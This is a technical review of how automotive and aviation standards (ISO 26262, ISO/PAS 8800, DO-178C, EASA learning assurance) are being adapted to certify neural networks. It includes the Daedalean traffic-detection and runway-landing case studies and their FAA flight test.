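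The detectors generally improved as the networks became more accurate, but they were unstable. Among networks of similar accuracy, the share of inputs the system could accept at a 10 percent error rate varied by up to 20 percentage points when the unfamiliar inputs were real images, and by more when they were random noise. The risk of letting an unfamiliar input through was as high as 10 percent. Henriksson pointed out that a vehicle would combine several safeguards. Two detectors that each miss 10 percent of unfamiliar inputs would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but 10 percent if they missed the same inputs, and a map of techniques doesn't show how much their errors overlap.

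### ISO/PAS 8800

Borg and colleagues thought that closing the gap would probably take new standards rather than incremental updates to ISO 26262. ISO has since chosen to do both. In December 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers three sources of danger in an AI element: random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies. An output insufficiency is a wrong output caused by the limits of the model or its training, without any bug or broken part. Developers therefore do not have to treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, as the workshop participants had considered doing.

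ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI, notes that the specification still requires developers to fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults. For output insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a function is inadequate but has not malfunctioned. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

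The table below lists the main links to ISO 26262. The rows on Parts 3 and 4 follow a summary by the vendor Jama Software (2025), and those on Parts 6 and 8 follow the draft ISO circulated in August 2024.

| ISO 26262 | Connection with ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Part 3, clause 5: definition of the item under development | Helps to specify the inputs the AI system must handle (clause 9) |
| Part 3, clause 7, and Part 4, clause 6: functional and technical safety concepts | Can supply the AI system's safety requirements (clause 9) |
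| Part 4, clause 7: integration and testing | Tailored for integrating an AI system |
| Part 6: software development | Relevant clauses tailored or extended, with guidance for ML in Annex C |
| Part 8: supporting processes | Relevant clauses tailored or extended |

Annex C is titled "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML" in the draft and has one section on Part 4 and a longer one on Part 6. The committee thus adopted the method that Salay and colleagues had used on their own seven years earlier. The annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Annex F, also informative, addresses the workshops' question of what counts as a software unit within a neural network.

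ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much evidence is enough. In the draft, ISO explained that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore construct its own assurance argument. The specification also covers ML in general, without the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. An assessor deciding which verification methods a pedestrian detector needs at ASIL D will therefore find principles, but no equivalent of the graded tables in Part 6.

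### A stop-sign detector under the new specification

Hawkins's report follows a traffic-sign detector through part of the ISO/PAS 8800 process. Engineers first use ISO 26262 to determine how many stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this figure, the number of signs the vehicle will meet, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance, they derive requirements for the ML component:

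- It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements are much easier to test than "detect stop signs", and they answer, for one example, the workshops' question about accuracy targets. But a detector can meet a target for the percentage of frames and still be dangerous. If 20 signs each appear in the same number of frames, a detector that recognizes 19 of them in every frame and never recognizes the last one, perhaps because it is faded, scores exactly 95 percent. The team therefore also needs a requirement for each sign, such as a limit on consecutive misses.

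The limit on false detections depends just as much on the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1 percent means about 18 false stop signs a minute. The system that controls braking must wait until a stop sign has been detected in several frames, and engineers must check that false detections do not persist from one frame to the next.

ISO/PAS 8800 also allows for an AI system that meets its safety requirements only for some inputs. Developers must identify those limits and report them to the team responsible for the surrounding system, which can then add safeguards. Salay and Czarnecki had concluded that every failure on the test set was serious at every ASIL. Reporting known limits is a more workable rule for a model that will always make some errors, if the surrounding system can compensate.

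### Adoption and revision

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed twelve industry professionals, including researchers, and then conducted six more interviews to evaluate their proposals. Some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. Problems were spread throughout development.

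Part of the difficulty is that many software teams now release small changes continuously and check them against safety standards afterwards. Programmers can rewrite ordinary code that fails such a check, but when a model fails, the team may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld therefore recommend treating conformity as part of everyday development. Like the SMILE interviews, their study can identify obstacles but cannot measure how widespread those obstacles are, especially since the researchers found some participants through their supervisors' contacts.

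Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, also see gaps in the new specification and propose three additional lifecycle phases for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Developers would test the output of each phase for specified properties such as robustness and interpretability.

ISO 26262 is still being revised. In January 2024, the safety company UL Solutions forecast in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to ML and would not appear until 2027. On 3 March 2026, ISO recorded one part of the new edition at stage 20.60, which means that the comment period on a working draft has closed but the committee, enquiry and approval stages are still to come. Until the new edition appears, developers have to combine the 2018 text of Part 6 with ISO/PAS 8800.

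ISO/PAS 8800 is also due to become a series. On the same day in March, ISO registered a proposal for a part with general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts would build on it for specific methods such as ML. According to DIN's project pages, work on two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began on 2 June 2026. The report on metrics could help projects choose the thresholds that ISO/PAS 8800 currently leaves to them.

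## The EASA–Daedalean reports on neural network design assurance

The car industry left the gaps in ISO 26262 to a committee, but in aviation the regulator, EASA, worked on the same problem with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops software for autonomous flight and wanted approval for its own neural network. Their two research projects each ended in a report titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The first report appeared in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the second project, which ended in May 2021. It was published that month, and EASA reissued it in January 2024 with an appendix on graphics processors.

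### How far the reports examine DO-178C

The first project examined whether existing guidance could apply to neural networks. It focused on DO-178C and ARP4754A, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems. Chapter 3 of the 2020 report also compares other efforts of the time, including UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and the joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE were preparing. Cima and colleagues list the project's main results as a new W-shaped process, an investigation of how networks generalise, and a way to include networks in a safety assessment. The list does not include conclusions about individual DO-178C objectives.

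The second report discusses DO-178C on a few specific points, such as whether training software needs qualification as a development tool. Like the first report, it does not go through the objectives one by one. Only the appendix, which concerns hardware, resembles a clause-by-clause gap analysis.

Daedalean did not expect DO-178C to fit neural networks even if researchers learned to explain them. Future Transport-News' *Explainable AI* (2022) presents a short video that rejects explanation as a way to meet the standard and recommends demonstrating generalisation instead. The two reports follow the same strategy, keeping the existing guidance for everything around the trained model and adding a separate process, learning assurance, for the model itself.

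### The two camera systems

The first project's example was a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway, and the second's was a system that detects other aircraft. Each consists of a camera, a pre-processing step, a neural network and a final tracking or filtering step. Only the network involves machine learning.

The traffic system's camera takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software masks out parts of the aircraft itself and cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, so an image of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs 54 tiles. For each tile, the network returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a category, such as drone or rotorcraft, and a confidence value. The tracker, which is also ordinary software, joins detections from successive images into tracks, discards tracks it cannot confirm, and fills short gaps by extrapolation.

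This design uses machine learning only on single images and leaves everything that depends on time to the tracker. Salay and colleagues had recommended a similar restriction for cars when they objected to end-to-end learning. Cima and colleagues give the same reason, that engineers should confine hard-to-guarantee functions to the smallest possible part of the system.

### The W-shaped process

The W has two descents and two ascents, while the V has one of each. Developers first work down from the requirements to a trained model and check it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check the converted version.

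| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Requirements on the aircraft system | Requirements for the ML component |
| Data management | Requirements for the component | Training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Requirements and data sets | Error measures, candidate models, selection strategy and training tools |
| Model training | Training and validation sets | The best-performing model |
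| Learning process verification | That model and the test set | Performance estimate and failure cases |
| Model implementation | The verified model | A version for the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | That version | Evidence on accuracy, running time and memory |
| Independent data and learning verification | Data and results from earlier steps | Confirmation that the data were suitable and correctly used |
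| Requirements verification | The integrated component | Evidence that it meets its requirements |

The first and last steps follow ARP4754A. For the traffic system, the requirements limit operation to clear daytime weather, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, and to heights of at least 300 feet above the ground. They allow up to 60 degrees of roll. The images collected during data management must cover these conditions. If they included no steep turns, the developers would be making claims about conditions they had never sampled. Likewise, the landing system needs runway images that cover its own permitted conditions.

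The developers choose their error measures before training starts and keep the test set out of the training cycle. Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report's somewhat misleading wording about the test set.

Learning process verification has to identify failure cases as well as measure an error rate. For example, Daedalean's traffic system consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. Such a systematic error needs a different remedy from an isolated false detection, because the tracker may filter out an error in a single image but not one that recurs in every image.

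In the independent check near the end, reviewers assess whether the data match the requirements and whether the model learned what the developers intended. One technique generates images that maximise the network's confidence that a helicopter is present. If those images show a brand logo, the network has learned to recognise the logo.

### The generalisation guarantee

Under DO-178C, developers show that each part of a program complies with a requirement. For a trained network, learning assurance replaces this with a statistical guarantee, of the kind Vidot and colleagues describe, that the error in service will differ from the error measured during development by at most ε.

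Cima and colleagues say that correct data and learning assurance provide "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the ...". This claim is too strong because the mathematics limits only an average, and they acknowledge elsewhere that individual outputs remain subject to statistical noise.

One way to obtain ε is from the complexity of the model. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound states that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data is at most

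√((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible assignment of two labels matches the output of some model in the class. For a network with *W* weights, *L* layers and ReLU activations, *d* grows at most in proportion to *W* × *L* × log *W*.

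With δ set to 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| VC dimension *d* | Examples *n* | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 8.7 |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 55 |
| 100 million | 12 trillion | 1.0 |

The bound would thus allow a network with 100 million weights to fail on more than half of new images, even if it made no errors on a billion training images. A camera taking six images a second would need over 60,000 years to collect the 12 trillion images in the last row. Even these figures are optimistic, because they set *d* equal to the number of weights, and the formula for ReLU networks allows a much larger value.

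The bound is so loose because it must hold for every model the architecture can represent, including models that have merely memorised their training data. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, for instance by compressing the network, but these can require further optimisation or changes to the model.

A test set gives a far tighter bound, since Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images applies to a network of any size. Cima and colleagues allow developers to rely on complexity bounds, testing or both. For a network of 100 million weights, almost all of the guarantee has to come from testing.

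If developers try 100 models on the same 10,000 test images and keep the best, the margin must hold for all 100 models, which raises it to about 2.0 points. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points for a single model requires about 1.8 million independent images. Successive video frames are far from independent, so a long flight may provide much less evidence than its number of images suggests.

### Misses that persist and inputs that differ

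An average error rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, so Cima and colleagues want developers to measure errors on subsets of the operating conditions. This matters especially for the tracker, which can compensate for occasional misses but not for long runs of them. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If every miss has the same lasting cause, such as a dark helicopter against a dark forest, the chance is close to 1 in 10.

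The tracker also needs accurate confidence values. About 70 percent of the detections that a network makes with 70 percent confidence should be correct. Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks tended to meet this standard, but later found that larger networks with newer training methods did not. Developers can rescale the confidence values after training, and should check them whether or not they do.

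The guarantee holds only for inputs like those in the development data. To check this, engineers can monitor simple quantities such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast, and compare them with that data. But a single colour tile contains 786,432 numbers, so a few summary measures cannot capture everything unusual about it. More powerful detectors, which compress the image into fewer dimensions or compare several models, are harder to interpret.

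Cima and colleagues require developers to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs would escape detection. The unstable detectors in Henriksson's experiments suggest that this estimate will be difficult to make. The statistical guarantee therefore depends on the detector, a second statistical component whose reliability developers must establish.

### Moving the model to the aircraft

Training usually takes place on powerful commercial machines, while the finished model runs on a certified aircraft computer. Moving the model can change its behaviour. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the rounding.

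Quantisation causes larger changes. It replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with, for example, 8-bit integers, which many chips process faster. If weights range from −1 to 1, the values that can be stored are 2/255 apart, so a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, which represents about 0.502. Each error is small, but a network may contain millions of them. Pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little, changes the model more visibly and often involves further training.

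Cima and colleagues describe several conditions under which a guarantee could still hold after the transfer. The strictest requires the original and converted models to give identical outputs for every input. A weaker condition requires the two outputs for each input to be close to each other, and a still weaker one requires them to be close only on average. Developers may be unable to prove any of these after pruning the model or completely changing the hardware and software.

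Developers can avoid most of the problem by measuring the final model's errors directly on the aircraft's computer. A test on fresh data usually does not depend on how they obtained the weights, and neither does a complexity bound, provided that the model belongs to the class the bound covers. Measuring errors on the aircraft's computer is slow, because a computer built for real-time use is not meant to process large data sets. At six images a second, one million images would take about 46 hours.

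The same reasoning addresses a problem with tool qualification under DO-178C. The standard requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Software used to train a neural network could introduce errors into the airborne model, so it would fall into the most demanding category of tools. Cima and colleagues doubt that such software could meet the requirements for that category. TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, contained more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python source files in April 2021, and it runs on top of proprietary drivers.

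If developers verify the trained model thoroughly enough, they may not need to qualify the software that produced it. But DO-178C expects verification against requirements, and a neural network's requirements are only partial. The argument therefore works only if the regulator accepts a statistical test in place of the missing ones.

The comparison with ordinary software also fails for pruning. Cima and colleagues liken removing unused weights to removing dead code, meaning code that serves no purpose in the program, but leave open whether DO-178C should treat the two alike.

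### Separate rules for software, hardware and learning

The second report divides the system among existing and new forms of assurance:

| Part of the system | Guidance |
|---|---|
| System requirements and integration | ARP4754A |
| Software on the aircraft's computer | AMC 20-115D, which accepts DO-178C |
| Electronic hardware | AMC 20-152A |
| Data, training and the trained model | Learning assurance, in addition to the above |

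The pre-processing and tracking software can satisfy DO-178C as written. The program that executes the network is also ordinary software, and developers can specify it exactly because the network's structure and weights define the calculation it must perform. Developers then need learning assurance to show that those weights produce acceptable behaviour.

This division is sensible, but it leaves the main difficulty unresolved. If the weights count as part of the software, the applicant still has to justify them under the objectives on low-level requirements and traceability. If they count as data covered by learning assurance, those objectives become easy to meet for the remaining code. Cima and colleagues do not match the steps of the W to the DO-178C objectives they would replace, so the applicant would have to agree on the match with the regulator.

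### Why graphics processors are hard to certify

A large network needs much more computing power than traditional avionics. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second could require about 10 trillion operations a second and have about 100 million parameters. Stored as 8-bit numbers, those parameters would take up about 100 megabytes, whereas the pre-trained network on NASA's F-15 had to fit into 512 kilobytes.

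Central processors with certification evidence exist, but they are too slow for such a network. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast enough, because they perform thousands of calculations in parallel, but their makers disclose little about how they work. In the appendix, Daedalean compares GPUs with the objectives of AMC 20-152A for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices:

| Objective | What it requires | Daedalean's assessment |
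|---|---|---|
| COTS-2 | Access to technical data, and a mature device for the highest levels | Vendors keep the data secret and replace designs within a few years |
| COTS-3 | Evidence of reliability if used outside the maker's limits | Hard, because temperature and voltage can change the timing unpredictably |
| COTS-4 | A way to show compliance for built-in microcode that the maker has not qualified | Not feasible outside normal operating conditions without the vendor's full cooperation |
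| COTS-5 | Assessment of the device's known errors | Lists of errors are rarely available |
| COTS-7 | Verification of how the device is used, including its interface with software | No vendor of a powerful enough device would disclose sufficient information |

The microcode is a set of low-level programs inside the chip. One AMD design had about 650 kilobytes of it, which controlled functions such as power management and the scheduling of calculations. Manufacturers may also sell chips with faulty regions switched off, so two GPUs sold as the same product can route data differently and take different amounts of time to finish the same task. This is a serious problem for a system with a strict deadline.

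A second set of guidance, AMC 20-193, covers multi-core processors. It assumes that engineers assign programs to cores at start-up, whereas a GPU distributes its work continuously. Daedalean thought engineers might get round this by measuring a neural network's routines and modelling their timing, since a network runs a small number of fixed routines on many pieces of data. It judged compliance hard but "not infeasible", although it thought missing documentation might make some objectives impossible to meet.

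Several hardware objectives are, in gap-analysis terms, unsatisfiable with the GPUs that Daedalean examined. Unlike the traceability problem, which exists because nobody knows how to link a network's weights to individual requirements, this gap is mainly commercial. GPU makers know how their chips schedule work, and the objectives could become satisfiable if a vendor released that information. Daedalean saw little economic reason for vendors to do so, because aviation buys few chips. Its analysis dates from 2021, so it may not apply to later devices.

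Daedalean preferred field programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the buyer can configure. Developers can inspect and verify that logic, and some of these chips come with part of the certification evidence. But developers have to verify both the new logic and its instruction set, and they probably need a special compiler to translate the network. Chips manufactured for a single application can be more efficient but cost more upfront.

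### Monitors and the assurance level

Cima and colleagues disagree with proposals to give a network a low assurance level and rely on a simpler monitor for safety, as in the automotive safety cage. ASTM F3269-17, a US standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such an arrangement, in which a monitor switches control to a trusted recovery function. EASA does not recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

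They accept that the approach can work when a simple safe action exists, as when a taxiing aircraft stops after drifting from the centreline. But stopping on an active runway may be dangerous. A traffic-detection monitor that recognised every missed aircraft would itself have to detect aircraft, so it would be as complex as the network. Switching between controllers can also introduce new hazards. And even a perfect monitor would only detect that the network had failed, not make the network perform its function.

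Their alternative is to assign a relatively high assurance level to the network, the tracker and the detector of unfamiliar inputs together. Whether this is necessary depends on how the aircraft uses the output. One version of the traffic system only advises a pilot. Another feeds an autonomous flight computer, where misleading traffic information counts as catastrophic, the category that normally leads to Level A. Neither report shows that learning assurance gives enough confidence for that level. The public version of the second report omits the fault tree analysis and the assignment of levels because they are confidential.

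### An applicant among the authors

Daedalean had a commercial stake in these conclusions because the traffic system was one of its products. One of the second report's two principal authors came from Daedalean and the other from EASA. In December 2021, seven months after the report appeared, the avionics maker Avidyne applied for approval to install PilotEye, a traffic detector that uses Daedalean's software, on a list of aircraft models. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* states that the application went to the FAA, with EASA validating it at the same time.

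The partnership gave EASA practical knowledge that an outside analyst would struggle to obtain. Daedalean could not get the information it needed even after partly reverse-engineering a GPU driver and signing confidentiality agreements with vendors, which is good evidence of an obstacle. Daedalean's finding that neural networks are feasible in safety-critical avionics deserves more caution, because approval of its products depended on regulators agreeing with that finding, and outsiders cannot check the confidential safety calculations. The report states that its contents create no expectation of future certification. The FAA later tried the W-shaped process on Daedalean's landing system.

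### What EASA adopted

EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for consultation in April 2021. EASA (2021) limited the guidance to Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a human. The draft included the visual landing system as a use case. It also renamed parts of the W, changing "data verification", for instance, to "independent data and learning verification", and the second joint report used the new names. EASA issued the guidance in December 2021, and according to Avionics News (2023), it requires applicants to comply with the W-shaped process.

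EASA published the second edition of this concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The edition keeps learning assurance as a central concept and adds teamwork between humans and AI. It also covers the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which developers design a component, and adjusts its objectives to the level of risk. The joint reports had left this adjustment, which they called proportionality, for later work.

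Applicants still need an accepted method for meeting an objective such as showing that data are representative. EASA therefore managed a two-year project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete means of compliance with learning assurance. In a separate project, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could contribute. Mathematical proofs could strengthen learning assurance where a statistical average is too weak, if engineers can state the property they want to prove.

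EASA began to turn the non-binding guidance in its concept paper into regulation under a task called RMT.0742, which also responds to the European Union's AI Act. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, together with means of compliance and guidance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes these as new, technology-independent requirements rather than adaptations of existing regulations. As in the joint reports, EASA thus chose to add a framework for AI instead of rewriting DO-178C.

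The consultation lasted three months. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* presents the proposal as the first step of the task, with a second planned for 2026. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that this first step is meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The proposal is therefore a better fit for the version of Daedalean's traffic detector that advises a pilot than for the version that steers an aircraft without one.

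## The FAA flight test of a neural network landing system

While EASA was preparing its guidance, the FAA worked with Daedalean to apply the W-shaped process to the company's runway landing system in flight. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. The FAA released the report on 23 May 2022, according to a company announcement on AVweb, *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022).

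The project was meant to test whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification and development assurance processes. To do so, its evidence had to serve the purposes of the DO-178C objectives that a neural network cannot meet literally. The FAA also wanted to know whether a camera could guide a light aircraft to a runway when GPS fails or someone interferes with its signal.

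### From a camera image to a position

The system's camera takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second. The software then works in five steps:

1. A neural network finds runways in the whole image, and ordinary tracking software follows them from one image to the next.
2. The pilot selects a runway, and the software reduces the area around it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the angle between its two sides.
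4. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, using the runway's width from a database.
5. A Kalman filter smooths the result by combining each new estimate with a prediction based on the aircraft's earlier motion.

The software needs the runway's width because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby. If the database lists a runway as 5 percent too narrow, the calculated distance and height will both be 5 percent too small. The angle of descent will still be right, because it depends only on the ratio of height to distance.

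The runway extractor combines four networks, each with about 2.25 million parameters. The developers trained them from different random starting points. Each network estimates its own uncertainty, and disagreement among the four adds to the total uncertainty.

The system gives guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, in daylight and with at least 4 kilometres of visibility. In its intended role, it only assists the pilot, who sees the estimated runway edges drawn over the camera image and can check whether they fit. Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a major failure in this role and assign the guidance function Level C. They also outline a version that steers an aircraft without a pilot. In that version, undetected wrong guidance could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground, so the guidance function would need Level A.

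### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from Avidyne flew a Cessna 182 with the system on two flights, with FAA observers on board. The flights included 18 test approaches:

| Flight | Runway | Earlier approaches used in training | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief interruptions on two during sharp turns |
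| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all, despite glare |
| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all, but from shorter distances as the light faded |

The system therefore gave guidance on 16 of the 18 approaches, including five of the seven to runways absent from its training data. If those seven count as independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate on new runways is 29 to 96 percent.

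On the first approach, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out, and its output stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. But Daedalean assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 metres, or about 0.4 degrees at the end of the guided section, so the comparison could detect only large errors.

Most of the problems had identifiable causes. At Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to settle on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty rose and it withheld guidance, which is a safe way to fail. During sharp turns, it lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. At another runway, a slightly wrong width in the database made the calculated distance and height too small. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

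The aircraft also returned to Melbourne, Florida, after each flight. On the second return, in light well below the permitted level, the system did not engage. FAA pilots said they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view.

These findings show that a flight test can reveal problems that analysis on paper misses. A statistical bound on the network's error does not cover a wrong database entry or a slow computer, and an analyst might never think of a river with two bridges. Balduzzi and colleagues used two of the observed failures as starting points for fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

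The system Daedalean flew was a prototype. The company had switched off the detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was unfinished, and had not yet built the monitoring that would warn a pilot when guidance was lost or wrong. The prototype ran on a commercial graphics processor, and its software was not meant to meet DO-178C.

### How many hours a failure rate requires

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/λ hours without a failure. One approach provides about 90 seconds of guidance, so some illustrative targets would require:

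| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 120 billion |

The 18 approaches provided about 27 minutes of guidance. Even if all of them had been perfect, the system's true failure rate could still have been as high as 15 percent of approaches.

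Balduzzi and colleagues propose using simulation to get around this limit. They draw random errors from the distribution they expect for the runway extractor, add them to the correct values for a simulated approach, and run the altered values through the Kalman filter. Each simulated approach costs almost nothing, but the results depend on the assumed errors. Their demonstration used two simulated approaches with 20 runs each and treated the errors in successive images as independent.

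Their own measurements contradict that assumption. Errors on the training approaches stayed correlated for about three seconds, so at six images a second, 18 successive images provide roughly as much information as one independent image. A 90-second approach yields 540 images but only about 30 independent measurements.

### Which steps Daedalean carried out

Balduzzi and colleagues call their account a detailed overview and not a full certification exercise. They carried out the early steps of the W-shaped process more fully than the later ones:

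| Part of the process | Carried out | Missing or only described |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Sample requirements for software and data | The full set |
| Data | Over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones | A labelled test set |
| Training | Repeated experiments with different settings | A full record of the experiments |
| Checking the trained model | Analysis of errors and of the image regions the network used | Independent test data and a study of robustness |
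| Moving the model to the aircraft | Conversion for a commercial graphics processor | Hardware and software fit for certification |
| Checking the converted model | Flight tests of the prototype | Measured differences from the original model |
| Final independent checks | None reported in detail | Review of data use and verification of all requirements |

The most serious omission is a test set, which Daedalean left out because the system was still being designed and because of the cost. It used validation data for the final evaluation instead. Developers use validation data to choose between models, so the flights were the best evidence from fresh data.

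The validation data already showed that the runway extractor did much worse on new runways. These figures are for the angle between the runway's sides, partway through training:

| Measure | New images from the training recordings | Runways absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 0.4° | 1.7° |
| Error exceeded in 5 percent of images | 1.8° | 6.6° |
| Errors within one stated standard deviation | 78% | 22% |

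About 68 percent of errors should fall within one predicted standard deviation. On new runways only 22 percent did, so the network greatly underestimated its uncertainty. This is dangerous because the Kalman filter gives more weight to estimates with low predicted uncertainty, and the system uses uncertainty to determine when to withhold guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some features of the training runways and needed further development.

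Balduzzi and colleagues then calculated a guarantee for the network's performance on new data. The guarantee is optimistic because they assumed that a test set of one million images would give the same results as the validation data, and they left out one runway on which the errors were biased. The calculation illustrates the method, but it cannot support a claim about arbitrary runways. A real test set of that size would be feasible, since they estimate that 20 annotators could label it in about six weeks.

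The data also had gaps. When Daedalean divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, about 700 contained at least one image. Many of the empty cells represented approaches too dangerous to fly just to collect data, so developers would have to fill them with altered or synthetic images. Daedalean also needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

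### What the report concluded about DO-178C

Cima and colleagues had not matched the W-shaped process to DO-178C. Balduzzi and colleagues do so for the ten groups into which the standard sorts its objectives, though not for each objective:

| DO-178C group | Evidence to add for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Planning | Plans for learning assurance and data, and standards for models |
| Development | Data requirements, data sets, model design and weights |
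| Verification of high-level requirements | None |
| Verification of design | Reviews of the model design and data, including data coverage |
| Verification of code and integration | Analysis of the network's performance |
| Testing | Results on the test set, before and after the move to the aircraft's computer |
| Verification of the testing | Review of the test set and its coverage of operating conditions |
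| Configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the authority (three groups) | None |

Four of the ten groups need no new kind of evidence. Daedalean's record-keeping shows why configuration management carries over easily. Its storage system gives each file a digital fingerprint and records the fingerprints of the files it came from, so an auditor can trace a trained network back to the images used to train it. However, DO-178C requires each part of the software to be traced to requirements, and this system traces the weights only as a whole.

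The mapping is weakest where it pairs data coverage with structural coverage, because data coverage does not reveal unintended functions. A data set could include every listed combination of weather, position and runway type, and the network could still mistake a river for a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues name the additional evidence but do not argue that it would achieve the purpose of the original objectives.

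In its report on the project, Daedalean presents the W-shaped process as a source of performance guarantees and considers the elements of a complete safety assessment to be in place. The FAA gave no verdict in the report, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The project showed that developers can follow much of the process on a real system and find weaknesses by doing so. It did not settle whether the process satisfies the intent of the FAA's rules.

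### The FAA's approach through individual applications

The FAA has since looked for answers in individual applications, whereas EASA chose to write general guidance first, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. It wants to begin with fixed models in less critical roles, use existing rules wherever they work, and settle new questions through issue papers, which record how a particular applicant will show that a novel feature meets the regulations.

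Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, took a small neural network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

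This case was much easier than runway detection. The function is only Level D, and Collins can use the original algorithm to generate correct answers for as many test inputs as it wants. Camera images have no comparable source of correct answers, so the agreement offers limited help to a company such as Daedalean.

The FAA is also concerned that the joint industry standard being prepared emphasises the development process over the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This suggests that completing every step of the W-shaped process would not be enough to satisfy the FAA.

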